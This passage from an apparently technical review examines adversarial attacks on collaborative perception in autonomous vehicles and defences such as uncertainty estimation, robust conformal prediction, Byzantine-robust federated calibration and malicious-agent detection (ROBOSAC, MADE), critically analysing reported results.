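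The perturbation budget is fixed at 0.5, but the scale of the feature values depends on training. If adding the variance head doubles the encoder's feature values, the same perturbation is half as strong relative to the message. The researchers lowered the budget to 0.3 for When2com but kept it at 0.5 for every version of DiscoNet in this comparison.

The other is misleading gradients. When a class score is very close to 0 or 1, the gradient that PGD follows can be so small that it rounds to zero. PGD then makes no progress even though harmful perturbations exist, so the detector looks robust only because the attack failed. An attacker who knows this can use the raw scores, before the network converts them to values between 0 and 1, or start PGD from several random points.

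The experiments do not rule this out. PGD starts from the unmodified message and takes coarse steps of 0.1 within a budget of 0.5, so the perturbation of each feature value is always a multiple of 0.1. Although the attackers have full knowledge of TUQCP, their attack uses only the class loss, which makes it white-box but not adaptive.

The order in which the researchers added the components also affects how much of the gain each one appears to produce. There is no result for DiscoNet with adversarial training but no variance head. Tu and colleagues had found adversarial training highly effective on its own, so it might have produced much of the gain if added first. The results therefore show that the combination beats an undefended detector, but not that estimating uncertainty improves on ordinary adversarial training.

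### Training that fails at some budgets

Another test varied the PGD budget and the number of iterations. AP changes even without an attack at test time, so the settings must have affected training, and each row below describes a separately trained detector. AP is measured at IoU 0.5.

| Budget | PGD iterations | AP, no attack in the test | AP, attack in the test | KL loss, no attack in the test | KL loss, attack in the test |
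|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 41.43 | 41.39 | 567 | 587 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 56.25 | 54.04 | 130 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 54.48 | 47.74 | 417 | 467 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 42.87 | 41.30 | 581 | 579 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 17.71 | 17.70 | 874 | 871 |

Adversarial training at a budget of 0.9 must have failed, because the model's AP is as low when all the messages are honest as it is under attack. The researchers attribute the low AP to an extremely strong attack that makes it hard for the model to distinguish malicious information, but the strength of the attack in the test cannot explain a low AP when there is no attack. A network that had only learned to ignore every message could still use the ego agent's own feature map and should score about as well as a lone vehicle. This model scores less than half of that, and less than the original DiscoNet does under the standard attack.

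The detector trained with the smallest budget, which limits perturbations to 0.1, scores 41.43 with honest messages, 13 points below the detector trained with a budget of 0.5. This is also puzzling, because such small perturbations should disturb training the least and leave the score close to the 68.82 the detector reaches with a variance head and no adversarial training. The researchers attribute the result to TUQCP working better when perturbations are moderately noticeable. That might account for better resistance to strong attacks, but not for worse detection with honest messages.

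The attack in that test also has almost no effect, lowering AP by 0.04. Its step size equals the whole budget, so the search is crude: after the first step, each value can only stay where it is, return to its original value or move on to the opposite limit.

Accuracy on honest messages is lower when training uses more PGD iterations, which fits what Tu and colleagues saw with stronger attacks. The KL loss changes even more, falling from 417 to 130 when the iterations are reduced from 25 to 15 and the test includes no attack. With 15 iterations, TUQCP is better on every measure in the table, though its results under attack come from a weaker test attack than the standard one.

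None of these results have error bars or repeated runs. Since one training setting can move AP by 10 points or more, the differences of 3 to 4 points between components could easily be due to chance. The 22-point gain over the undefended DiscoNet is less likely to be, especially as three other detectors improve by about as much.

A more informative test would be to train one detector and attack it with a range of budgets. AP should fall steadily as the budget grows. If it levelled off well above zero even with very large perturbations from most agents, that would suggest that either the network relies mainly on the ego agent's data or the attack is not working properly.

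### Attacks that aim at the box or at its uncertainty

The researchers tested whether the protection extends to other attacks by changing the loss that PGD maximizes, presumably keeping the same budget and search method.

| Loss the attack maximizes | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 | KL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.48 | 46.61 | 417 |
| Class | 47.74 | 42.08 | 467 |
| Position | 54.08 | 49.25 | 356 |
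| Class and position | 47.74 | 42.08 | 463 |

The TUQCP preprint concludes that the method is robust against different attacks. But the detector has better AP at IoU 0.7 and better KL loss under the position attack than under no attack, so this attack is a weak test of robustness. The preprint's update rule subtracts the gradient, which lowers a loss instead of raising it. For the class loss, this must be a misprint, because the attack does reduce accuracy. For the position loss, however, the results look like what a step in the wrong direction would produce. The published numbers don't show whether that happened or whether PGD failed to find a harmful perturbation.

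$\sigma$ can help when an attack shifts a box, but not when it removes one. The class attack mainly tests whether the detector still finds cars across the whole scene, not whether it finds one chosen car. The 47.74 is therefore weak evidence about whether TUQCP would keep detecting the oncoming car for the driver waiting at the junction.

None of the attacks includes $\sigma$ in its objective, either. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that does target uncertainty, the Optimal Size Attack, and trains models against it. The attack maximizes uncertainty so that conformal prediction produces larger, less informative prediction sets. TUQCP's training perturbs messages only to cause classification errors, so $\sigma$ has never been exposed to an attack that targets it directly.

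### The conformal step and the missing coverage

The researchers credit conformal prediction with a 3.9% gain in accuracy, the average of the relative increases in AP at IoU 0.5 (from 45.12 to 47.74) and IoU 0.7 (from 41.23 to 42.08). But the gain must come from something else, because AP depends only on the boxes and their class scores. Multiplying $\sigma$ by $\hat{q}$ changes the width of the interval around a box, but not the box or its class score.

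The simplest explanation is random variation between training runs. Two others involve the training procedure. First, the preprint's algorithm computes $\hat{q}$ before each update of the network. If $\hat{q}$ entered the loss, it would change how strongly position errors influence the network, but the formula for $L_{\text{UQ}}$ does not contain it. Second, the stated objective covers the validation scenes as well as the training scenes. Training on these ten extra scenes could improve accuracy a little, but it would also spoil the calibration. A network's errors are usually smaller on scenes it has trained on than on new ones, so $\hat{q}$ would be too small.

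The researchers also report that conformal prediction reduces uncertainty by 5.2%, and that adversarial training reduces it by 38.6%. These percentages combine the falls in the KL loss and the NLL, neither of which measures how wide the intervals are. Multiplying every $\sigma$ by a factor $q$ changes the average KL loss to

$$\frac{A}{q^2} + \log q + B$$

where $A$ is half the average of $(e/\sigma)^2$ and $B$ is the average of $\log \sigma$. With a loss in the hundreds, $A$ dominates, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to make the intervals wider. A factor of about 31 would bring it from 467 to about 4, or lower if the typical $\sigma$ is below 1. A fall in the loss may therefore mean smaller errors or larger intervals, but not that the detector has become more certain.

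The KL loss fell from 491 to 467 with the conformal step, a drop that widening every interval by about 3% would produce. If the errors had followed the predicted bell curves, $\hat{q}$ would have been 1.645, and an overconfident variance head should normally need a larger value. Either most errors were small and a few were enormous, or the researchers computed the loss from $\sigma$ before calibration. The second seems more likely, because their formulas for both the KL loss and the NLL use the uncalibrated $\sigma$. In that case, neither score measures the effect of conformal prediction.

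By its formula, the NLL is the KL loss plus a constant, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$ or 0.92, so it adds no independent evidence. Most of the reported pairs differ by exactly that amount. In three pairs the difference has the wrong sign, as if someone had swapped the two values. In four others the difference is another number, such as 2.78 for the version with a variance head and adversarial training. These discrepancies are too small to affect any comparison, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables carefully.

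For the same type of detector on the same dataset, Su and colleagues reported an NLL of 10.015 with direct modelling and no attack, compared with 619 here. The two studies describe the boxes differently and may average over different sets of detections, so the ratio of about 60 can't be interpreted precisely. But even after calibration and with no attack, TUQCP's reported NLL is still 418. If that value comes from the intervals a planner would receive, some of those intervals are far too narrow.

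We cannot tell from an average how many intervals are too narrow. A KL loss of 467 could arise if every error were about 31 standard deviations, in which case an uncalibrated 90% interval of ±1.645$\sigma$ would never contain the true position. It could also arise if nine errors in ten were within one standard deviation and the tenth were about 97, in which case the same intervals would have 90% coverage. A planner could work with a detector that had the second pattern of errors if it had some other protection against the rare large ones, but not with a detector that had the first.

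Counting how often $\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}\sigma$ contains the true position would distinguish these cases, and it requires only the test results that the researchers already had. They chose a coverage target of 90%, but report neither the coverage nor the width of the intervals, with or without an attack. Their algorithm uses PGD to perturb only the training frames and computes $\hat{q}$ from validation frames with honest messages. When an attacker then changes the messages, this breaks the condition for conformal prediction's 90% guarantee.

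## What conformal prediction guarantees when the data are attacked

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage however accurate the detector is and however its errors are distributed, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones. The TUQCP preprint does not report coverage, so most evidence on how attacks affect the guarantee, and on how to restore it, comes from image classifiers. For a classifier, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of an interval, and coverage is the share of images whose set contains the true label.

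### Where the 90% comes from

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes split conformal prediction, the standard version, for classifiers. For a box coordinate, the scores are $S_i = |e_i|/\sigma_i$ and the interval is $\hat y \pm \hat q \sigma$, as in TUQCP. The value $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the scores of the $n$ calibration cases are sorted in increasing order, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate.

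With 1,000 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901. If the 901st smallest score is 2.1, a car with a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m gets an interval of ±0.42 m. The interval misses the car exactly when the car's score is above 2.1.

The proof needs only the order of the scores. If the 1,000 calibration scores and the new score $S_{n+1}$ are exchangeable, every ordering of the 1,001 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions, and the interval contains the true value if it takes one of the first 901:

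$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{901}{1001} \ge 0.9$$

(Ties can only raise this probability.) An attack changes the new score but not the other thousand. If a malicious agent moves the box until it is 2 m off and $\sigma$ stays at 0.2 m, the score is 10. That puts it at or near position 1,001 every time, so the positions are no longer equally likely and the calculation fails. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that very small adversarial perturbations reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal sets on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero.

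### Frames from the same scene

Driving data fit the exchangeability assumption poorly even when no agent is malicious. The ten validation scenes in the TUQCP experiments contain 1,000 frames, but these are not independent samples, because a car that is hard to locate in one frame is usually still hard to locate a fifth of a second later.

In the extreme case, all 100 frames of a scene have the same score, so the 901st smallest score is that of the worst scene. A new scene has a 1/11 chance of being worse than all ten, so coverage is 91% on average over many possible calibration sets. A manufacturer has only one calibration set, though, and there is an 11% chance that it gives less than 80% coverage on new scenes. With 1,000 independent cases, coverage would lie between 88% and 92% about 95% of the time. These figures follow from the beta distribution that Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski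 (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, give for the coverage of a fixed calibration set.

Real scenes are less uniform than that, but errors still occur in consecutive frames. An interval that misses the oncoming car in one frame will probably also miss it in the next few, when the driver has to decide what to do. Shuffling all the frames before dividing them into calibration and test data would hide the problem, because most test frames would have a near-copy in the calibration set.

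*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) restates a result by Oliveira and colleagues that replaces the assumption of strict exchangeability with error terms. Coverage can miss its target by up to the sum of these terms, which measure how well the calibration scores represent new data. Dependence between frames makes the terms larger, so the guarantee needs many scenes, and extra frames from the same scenes add little.

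### Calibrating on attacked data

Bao and colleagues point out that conformal prediction's guarantee still holds when all the calibration and test cases, or a random selection of them, have been perturbed, as long as the procedure is the same for both. A defender who expects an attack can therefore apply it to the calibration data first.

In the example, suppose the defender expects attacks that move a box by 0.5 m in whichever direction makes its error worse. With a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m for every car, this adds 2.5 to each calibration score. The 901st score rises from 2.1 to 4.6, and the interval widens from ±0.42 m to ±0.92 m. If the attack is as expected, coverage is 90%. Coverage is higher under a weaker attack, but if an attack moves the box by 2 m, the true value falls outside the interval every time. When nobody attacks, the car waiting to turn still leaves more than twice the margin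 it needs.

Qian and Xing measured the same pattern on four sets of small images, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They calibrated on images attacked with a budget of 8/255 or 16/255, then varied the budget of the test attack around that value. Coverage rose with the strength of the calibration attack and fell with the strength of the test attack. They also measured the range of test budgets that kept coverage between 88% and 92%. Their theory, an approximation for small perturbations, predicts that a stronger calibration attack moves this range upwards without changing its width. In the experiments the range also widened, so the approximation may be too rough for budgets of this size.

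Both attacks in these experiments used the single-step fast gradient sign method. PGD usually causes larger errors with perturbations of the same maximum size, so calibrating with the single-step attack could leave coverage too low against PGD. A malicious agent can also choose when to attack, for example by waiting until a car is about to turn, and no calibration set contains cases that an opponent selected this way.

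### Widening the interval by the worst possible change

Robust conformal prediction aims to cover the true value under every perturbation within a budget, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. Gendler, Weng and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. Let $x$ be the honest input and $\tilde x$ any version of it within the budget $\epsilon$. The method replaces each score with a lower bound:

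$$\underline{s}(\tilde x, y) \;\le\; \min_{\|x' - \tilde x\| \le \epsilon} s(x', y)$$

The prediction set then contains every value $y$ with $\underline{s}(\tilde x, y) \le \hat q$. The unattacked input $x$ is one of the candidates $x'$, so if the ordinary set for $x$ contains the true value, the robust set for $\tilde x$ contains it too. Coverage therefore stays at 90% or above. Calculating a bound close to the real minimum is difficult, but a loose bound makes the set too large to use.

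Gendler and colleagues used randomised smoothing. The network processes many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and the method averages the scores. A small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the average cannot change much. For a score between 0 and 1 whose average is $p$, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$, the average after an attack is at least

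$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon/\nu\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\nu = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, an average of 0.60 can fall to 0.40 but no further. The budget here limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, while the PGD budgets in earlier experiments limited each value separately.

The formula assumes the exact average, but a computer can only estimate it from a finite number of copies. Gendler and colleagues did not correct for the estimation error, so their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many copies. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, correcting for it made the prediction sets contain every label. Later smoothing methods produced usable sets but needed around 10,000 copies of each input.

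BinCP, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, records only whether each noisy copy of an input scores above a threshold for a label. If a label normally has to pass the threshold on 60% of the copies, the formula above lowers the requirement to 40%. The same calculation works for every input, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test case. Yes-or-no counts also allow a tighter correction for using a limited number of copies, so about 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10.

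Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of copies to one with RCP1, a method that applies the formula to the coverage instead of the score. With the same noise and budget, an attack can lower a coverage of 90% to 78% at worst. To keep 90% under attack, they calibrate for 96.3%, which with 1,000 cases means taking the 964th smallest score instead of the 901st. However, the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over fresh random noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. The size of the prediction sets also varies more from one draw of the noise to the next.

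Massena and colleagues build a network whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so they don't need to add noise. Multiplying this fixed number, called the Lipschitz constant, by the budget and by a similar constant for the score gives an upper bound on the change in the score. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.02, their sets averaged 111 labels with 97.4% coverage, and the method took 0.012 seconds per image. An earlier smoothing method took 7.92 seconds with about 1,000 copies and returned all 1,000 labels. A set of 111 labels is still vague, and coverage well above 90% suggests that the bound is too cautious for most images.

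*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses verification software to calculate bounds on a network's output. This method needs access to the network's parameters, and it scales so poorly that Massena and colleagues could not apply it to ImageNet.

| Method | Guarantee within the budget | Network runs per input | Typical budget | Reported size of the sets |
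|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues | Only with infinitely many copies | About 10,000 | – | All labels after correction |
| BinCP (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski) | Every perturbation | About 150 | 0.25 | Half of Jeary and colleagues' at 0.02 |
| RCP1 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | On average over fresh noise | 1 | 0.25 | Like BinCP with 64–128 runs |
| Lipschitz networks (Massena and colleagues) | Every perturbation | 1 | 0.02 | 111 of 1,000 labels on ImageNet |
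| Verification (Jeary and colleagues) | Every perturbation | 1, plus the verifier | 0.02 | Twice BinCP's at 0.02 |

Each of the 150 runs would have to take less than 0.7 ms to fit into one LiDAR sweep. If the noise were added to the received feature maps, only the fusion and decoding steps would need repeating, but even that would be very hard to do in that time. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that a large image pipeline took 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet pictures with one run each, and 71 minutes with 128 runs each. RCP1 therefore looks like the most practical smoothing method for a vehicle.

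A developer can also keep the ordinary intervals and calculate how much an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues derive limits on this reduction that hold for all attack budgets at once. They found that the earlier limit by Gendler and colleagues contained a mathematical mistake, which a later paper repeated, and they correct it by using a second set of held-out data.

### Attacks that enlarge the prediction sets

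The Optimal Size Attack of Bao and colleagues enlarges prediction sets by raising a smoothed count of the labels that score above the true one. The attacker does not need to know the error rate the defender has chosen. The table shows the average number of labels in a set for classifiers with different kinds of adversarial training. TRADES and MART are established variants, and the last row is the researchers' own defence, which trains the classifier on their attack.

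| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.50 | 32.93 | 39.23 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 4.02 | 8.81 | 32.30 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.40 | 8.65 | 35.38 |
| Bao and colleagues | 1.24 | 3.11 | 8.41 | 32.07 |

Coverage stayed between 89.0% and 90.5% in every case because the researchers attacked the calibration images too, so part of the growth in prediction set size comes from the recalibrated threshold. Training on the attack clearly helps with ten classes, but with a hundred it gives almost the same result as TRADES.

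For a box, the equivalent attack raises $\sigma$ while leaving the predicted position correct, which can keep the car waiting at the junction. The guarantees above do not prevent this, because they do not limit the width of the interval.

### From a label to a frame full of boxes

Researchers have already applied conformal prediction to ordinary object detectors. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) forms a set of possible labels for each object in a camera image and then an interval for its bounding box. The interval covers the true box with the chosen probability for any known class. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each. When the class is uncertain, it uses the largest threshold among the possible labels.

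A 3D box has seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading. If each has its own 90% interval, the probability that all seven intervals contain the true values may be as low as 30%, because the seven 10% error rates can add up. Using the largest of the seven values of $|e|/\sigma$ as the score restores the 90% guarantee for the whole box but makes the intervals wider.

Under attack, the robust methods need a further step, because the score contains both the position and $\sigma$. Suppose a perturbation within the budget can move the box by at most $d$ and change $\sigma$ by at most $r$. If the honest interval contains the true position $y$, then for the attacked outputs $\tilde y$ and $\tilde\sigma$

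$$|y - \tilde y| \;\le\; \hat q\,(\tilde\sigma + r) + d$$

With $d = 0.1$ m, $r = 0.05$ m and $\tilde\sigma = 0.2$ m, the robust interval is ±0.63 m instead of ±0.42 m. Bao and colleagues note that the verification method extends to regression, which the theorem behind RCP1 also covers. The main RCP1 experiments test classification and segmentation, so they do not show how wide such intervals would be for boxes.

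Missed objects are a harder problem, because they have neither an interval nor a calibration score. If a detector finds 80% of the cars and its intervals cover 90% of those, only 72% of all cars lie inside an interval. An attack can lower the detection rate without changing the coverage of the detected cars. As with the NLL, a test restricted to matched boxes would also omit any box that an attack has moved too far to match. To reveal such attacks, the test has to include every real object and count a missing or unmatched box as a failure. Coverage cannot describe the error of a spoofed car, because the car has no true position.

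Conformal risk control, a related method, chooses a threshold that keeps an average loss, such as the miss rate, below a target. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended RCP1 to conformal risk control and tested this robust version on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. They marked every pixel that might belong to a given class, aiming to miss at most 15% of that class's pixels. The ordinary version missed 14.0% of the car pixels, and the robust version missed 8.3%. For pedestrians, the robust version increased the marked area from 18.9% to 25.2% of the picture, although pedestrians filled only 1.6% of it.

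A collaborative detector could mark cells of its bird's-eye-view map in the same way and warn the planner about a car that has no box. But because the loss is a share of pixels or cells, a large lorry would count for more than a motorcycle, and missing one small vehicle entirely would hardly affect the average.

### When the attacker can replace the whole message

All the robust methods above depend on the budget, but a malicious agent can send any numbers. Even the limits in published attacks on feature maps are large compared with the budgets these guarantees cover. On V2X-Sim, the feature map has 32 × 32 cells. If an attacker changes just one number in each of the 1,024 cells by 0.5, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.5 × 32 = 16, which is 64 times the budget of 0.25 in the smoothing experiments. The comparison is only rough because feature values and pixels have different scales.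 But the same guarantee at a length of 16 would require noise with a standard deviation of 32 in every number, which would probably make the message useless.

A milder form of the mismatch appears in Qian and Xing's test of the method of Gendler and colleagues. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and coverage fell below the target. The method's guarantee covers only changes with a small total length (L2 norm), and changing every pixel of a small image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7.

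Averaging over $N$ agents in the fusion step makes a Lipschitz bound $N$ times tighter from that step onward. Attention-based fusion does not tighten the bound this way, and Massena and colleagues exclude attention-based networks from their statement that most networks have a Lipschitz constant.

If the attacker can send anything, the ego agent needs a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's message. An interval computed and calibrated using only the ego agent's own sensors provides one, but it gives no position for a car hidden behind a truck. With several senders, the ego agent could leave out each sender in turn, compute an interval from the remaining data, and report the whole range that these intervals span. If at most one sender is malicious, at least one interval uses only honest data, so the range contains the true position at least as often as that interval does. This guarantee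 requires calibration on data with one sender missing, and it assumes that the malicious agent's view is no more important than that of a sender left out at random. The method also fails when only the malicious agent can see the car.

### Corrupted calibration data

So far we have assumed that nobody has tampered with the calibration data. A manufacturer that calibrates on its own recordings can protect them, but if a fleet updates $\hat q$ with data from many vehicles, an attacker could also corrupt the calibration data. In federated conformal prediction, each participant computes scores on its own data and sends a summary to a server, which estimates $\hat q$ for everyone.

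Malicious participants can attack this process by reporting scores near zero, which narrows the intervals, by reporting the largest possible scores, which widens them, or by adding random noise. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) and *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) both consider these three attacks.

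An attacker can widen the intervals more easily than narrow them. Suppose ten vehicles contribute 100 scores each, and the 901st smallest score sets the interval's width. If one vehicle reports only zeros, that score is the 801st smallest of the 900 honest ones, and coverage falls from 90% to about 89%, so one vehicle alone cannot make the intervals dangerously narrow. With four such vehicles, coverage falls to 83%. But if one vehicle reports 100 enormous scores, the 901st smallest is one of them, and the attacker can make the intervals as wide as they wish. One vehicle in ten can therefore make the intervals useless for the whole fleet.

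*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called Rob-FCP. Each participant summarises its scores in a histogram. The server computes each histogram's average distance to its nearest neighbours, using as many neighbours as an honest participant would have honest peers. It excludes the participants with the largest averages and computes $\hat q$ from the rest. If the number of malicious participants is unknown, the method estimates it. On five datasets, some of them medical, Kang and colleagues report coverage and set sizes comparable to those without malicious participants.

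The guarantee from Kang and colleagues requires honest participants to outnumber malicious ones. It weakens as the two numbers get closer and as honest participants' scores become less alike. Malicious participants could imitate an honest participant's histogram, but Kang and colleagues argue that doing so limits the harm they can do.

Vehicles may be a difficult case because their surroundings differ so much. A vehicle that drives mostly in snow would have unusually large errors, and the server might exclude it as malicious. The fleet's intervals would then be too narrow for snow. Vehicles also need true positions to compute their scores, which they rarely have on the road.

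### Coverage of the attacked car

The 90% is an average over all possible cases, as Massena and colleagues stress, so the intervals may rarely contain the true value for some groups. If 95% of the vehicles are cars and 5% are motorcycles, covering 94% of the cars and 14% of the motorcycles gives 90% overall. A developer can prevent this by collecting calibration data for motorcycles and setting a separate threshold for each class. This does not work for attacked objects, because the ego agent does not know which objects they are and the attacker decides what they look like.

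Suppose each frame has 20 cars, and in one frame out of 100 an attacker moves one of the boxes so far that the interval always misses the car. Coverage of the attacked cars is zero, but overall coverage falls only from 90% to 89.96%. Coverage normally varies by about one percentage point between calibration sets of 1,000 independent cases, so nobody would notice the drop.

Robust methods give more protection because their guarantee holds for every perturbation within the budget. They guarantee 90% coverage for a car drawn at random, but an attacker can choose the car. If coverage were independent from car to car, the probability that the intervals would cover all 20 cars in a frame despite any such perturbation could be as low as $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. A well-informed attacker could then find a car in most frames that the intervals would fail to cover under some allowed perturbation, though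 that car may not affect the ego vehicle's path.

A tester can measure the coverage of attacked cars directly. Adv-OPV2V, for example, has 300 scenarios for removal attacks, each with a known target, and the tester could use the same scenarios for attacks that shift the target's box. Coverage would be the share of scenarios in which the detector still outputs a box for the target and the interval contains the target's true position. With 300 scenarios and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish intervals that work from intervals that consistently fail under attack.

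## Finding the malicious agent from disagreement

Robust conformal intervals hold only while the attacker's perturbation stays within a budget, and a malicious agent has no reason to respect that limit. If the ego agent can identify the malicious sender, it can ignore that sender's messages, however large the perturbation. The standard deviation $\sigma$ describes how far a box may be from a real car's position, but it does not cover the possibility that the sender invented or erased the car, so the ego agent also needs to estimate how far it can trust the sender.

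Sensors cannot directly detect whether an agent is malicious, so the defences look for disagreement between agents that should see the same objects. However, the ego agent cannot itself check reports about areas it cannot see, which is where collaboration helps most. For example, a car waiting to turn left can check a neighbour's report about the truck in front of it, but not about the road hidden behind the truck.

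### Detecting with and without a teammate

ROBOSAC, the defence that Fang and colleagues propose, assumes that honest messages add to what the ego agent sees but do not overturn it:

1. Run the detector on the ego agent's own features.
2. Pick $s$ teammates at random, fuse their features with the ego agent's and run the detector again.
3. Pair up the boxes from the two runs and measure how well they overlap. If the results are close enough, accept the collaborative one.
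4. Otherwise, pick another group. After $N$ failed attempts, use the ego agent's own result.

If a share $\eta$ of the teammates is malicious, the probability of drawing at least one honest group is

$$1 - \big[1 - (1-\eta)^s\big]^N$$

If one of five teammates is malicious, a random group of three has a 51% chance of containing no malicious agent, and seven attempts raise the chance of finding at least one such group to 99%.

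This formula treats the members of a group as independent draws, as if the same teammate could appear twice, so it overestimates the chance of success for small teams. Only one of the five possible groups of four leaves out the malicious agent, so each attempt has a 20% chance of success, but the formula gives 41%. It therefore allows only nine attempts, which would succeed in 87% of frames instead of 99%. Fang and colleagues measured 89%. Reaching 99% would take 21 attempts.

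Each attempt requires running the fusion and decoding steps again, so the number of attempts matters. On a desktop graphics card, detection takes 17 ms when the ego agent works alone and 27 ms with teammates. About seven attempts fit between V2X-Sim frames, which are 200 ms apart, but only three would fit in a 100 ms LiDAR sweep. If the team stays the same, the ego agent can remember which teammates passed and skip the search in later frames.

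Fang and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on one V2X-Sim scene with six vehicles, one of them malicious. The attack reduced AP at IoU 0.5 to 39.7, below the 63.5 the ego agent scored alone. ROBOSAC raised it to 77.3 with up to seven attempts and to 69.8 with a single attempt. Collaborating with three honest teammates would have given 78.0. ROBOSAC also lost less accuracy than adversarial training when the attack changed. A detector trained against PGD scored 75.6 under PGD but only 43.2 under a different attack, while ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5.

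*CP-uniGuard* (2025) objects that ROBOSAC needs to know the share of malicious agents in advance, which a vehicle usually does not, and proposes a framework that works without it. The objection is only partly fair, because Fang and colleagues offer a way to estimate the share. The ego agent starts with all its teammates and tries smaller groups until the results agree. This took about 8 attempts in total when one agent in five was malicious, and 59 when four in five were.

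A more serious limitation is that ROBOSAC compares whole sets of boxes, so if an attack removes one car out of 20, the other 19 boxes still match. The untargeted attack in these tests changes the output so drastically that thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 all worked about equally well. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with a subtle effect on the output might get past the check. They say they know of no such attack, but the targeted attacks on shared features are of this kind.

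### Testing each sender separately

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tests one teammate at a time instead of a random group. The ego agent fuses its features with that teammate's and computes two measures of inconsistency.

The match loss compares the boxes that the ego agent detects alone with those it detects together with the sender. For each of its own boxes, the loss adds any fall in the class score and any loss of overlap:

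$$\max(p - p',\, 0) + (1 - \mathrm{IoU})$$

Here $p$ is the class score without the sender and $p'$ is the score with it. The reconstruction loss is computed from features instead of class scores. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, is trained to reproduce the change that an honest sender makes to the fused feature map. It tends to reproduce a malicious sender's change badly because its training data contained nothing similar.

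To decide how large a loss is suspicious, MADE borrows from conformal prediction. It computes the same loss for $n$ pairs of honest agents and turns the sender's loss into a p-value:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of honest pairs with a loss at least as large}}{n + 1}$$

If the sender is honest and exchangeable with the calibration pairs, the probability that $\hat p$ is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Two tests give an honest sender two chances to fail, so MADE applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which rejects the sender if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. With 2,800 honest pairs, a sender fails on match loss alone if at most 69 of them have a match loss at least as large as its own. The correction limits the false accusation rate to at most 5% if the two losses are independent or tend to rise together, and to at most 7.5% however they are related.

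These limits apply to each sender separately. With five honest teammates and independent errors, the ego agent would wrongly flag at least one of them as malicious in about 23% of frames. It loses the data from any sender it flags in that frame, which matters most when no other agent can see a car hidden from the ego agent.

On V2X-Sim, MADE detected 95.8% of malicious agents at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 59.3% at 0.05. It wrongly flagged 5.5–7.6% of honest agents, which is close to the target only because the errors of its two tests happened to offset each other. The match loss test alone flagged 12–15% of honest agents, and the reconstruction loss test alone flagged about 2%. The calibration scenes had two or three agents and the test scenes had four, so the honest cases were probably not exchangeable between the two sets.

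The table gives AP at IoU 0.5. The attack budget is 0.1 on V2X-Sim and 1.5 on DAIR-V2X. The last row shows the results for a defender who knows which agent is malicious.

| Defence | V2X-Sim, no attack | V2X-Sim, attacked | DAIR-V2X, no attack | DAIR-V2X, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 36.36 | 64.97 | 36.55 |
| ROBOSAC | 59.54 | 52.35 | 64.97 | 42.19 |
| MADE | 61.10 | 58.49 | 60.58 | 59.15 |
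| Perfect knowledge | 61.82 | 59.76 | 64.97 | 59.43 |

When there is an attack, MADE scores within about a point of a defender with perfect knowledge on both datasets. Without an attack, it loses accuracy on DAIR-V2X, which consists of real recordings. Each scene there has only one vehicle and one roadside unit, so a defender who rejects the unit is left with the vehicle alone, which scores 59.43. Honest collaboration adds 5.5 points, but MADE loses 4.4 of them when nobody attacks. Rejecting the roadside unit in 5% of frames would lower the score by only about 0.3 points, so MADE must reject it far more often. The match loss by itself scores 64.87 without an attack, which suggests that the reconstruction test causes the drop. Zhao and colleagues report data on false accusations only for V2X-Sim.

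Zhao and colleagues also test what they call an adaptive attack, in which several malicious agents compute their perturbations jointly so that each does less visible damage. With three malicious teammates and no honest ones, AP with MADE's defense was 43.97, below the 49.56 the ego agent would have scored by ignoring all of them. A stronger adaptive attack would also keep both losses below the rejection threshold.

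### Who can check the hidden car

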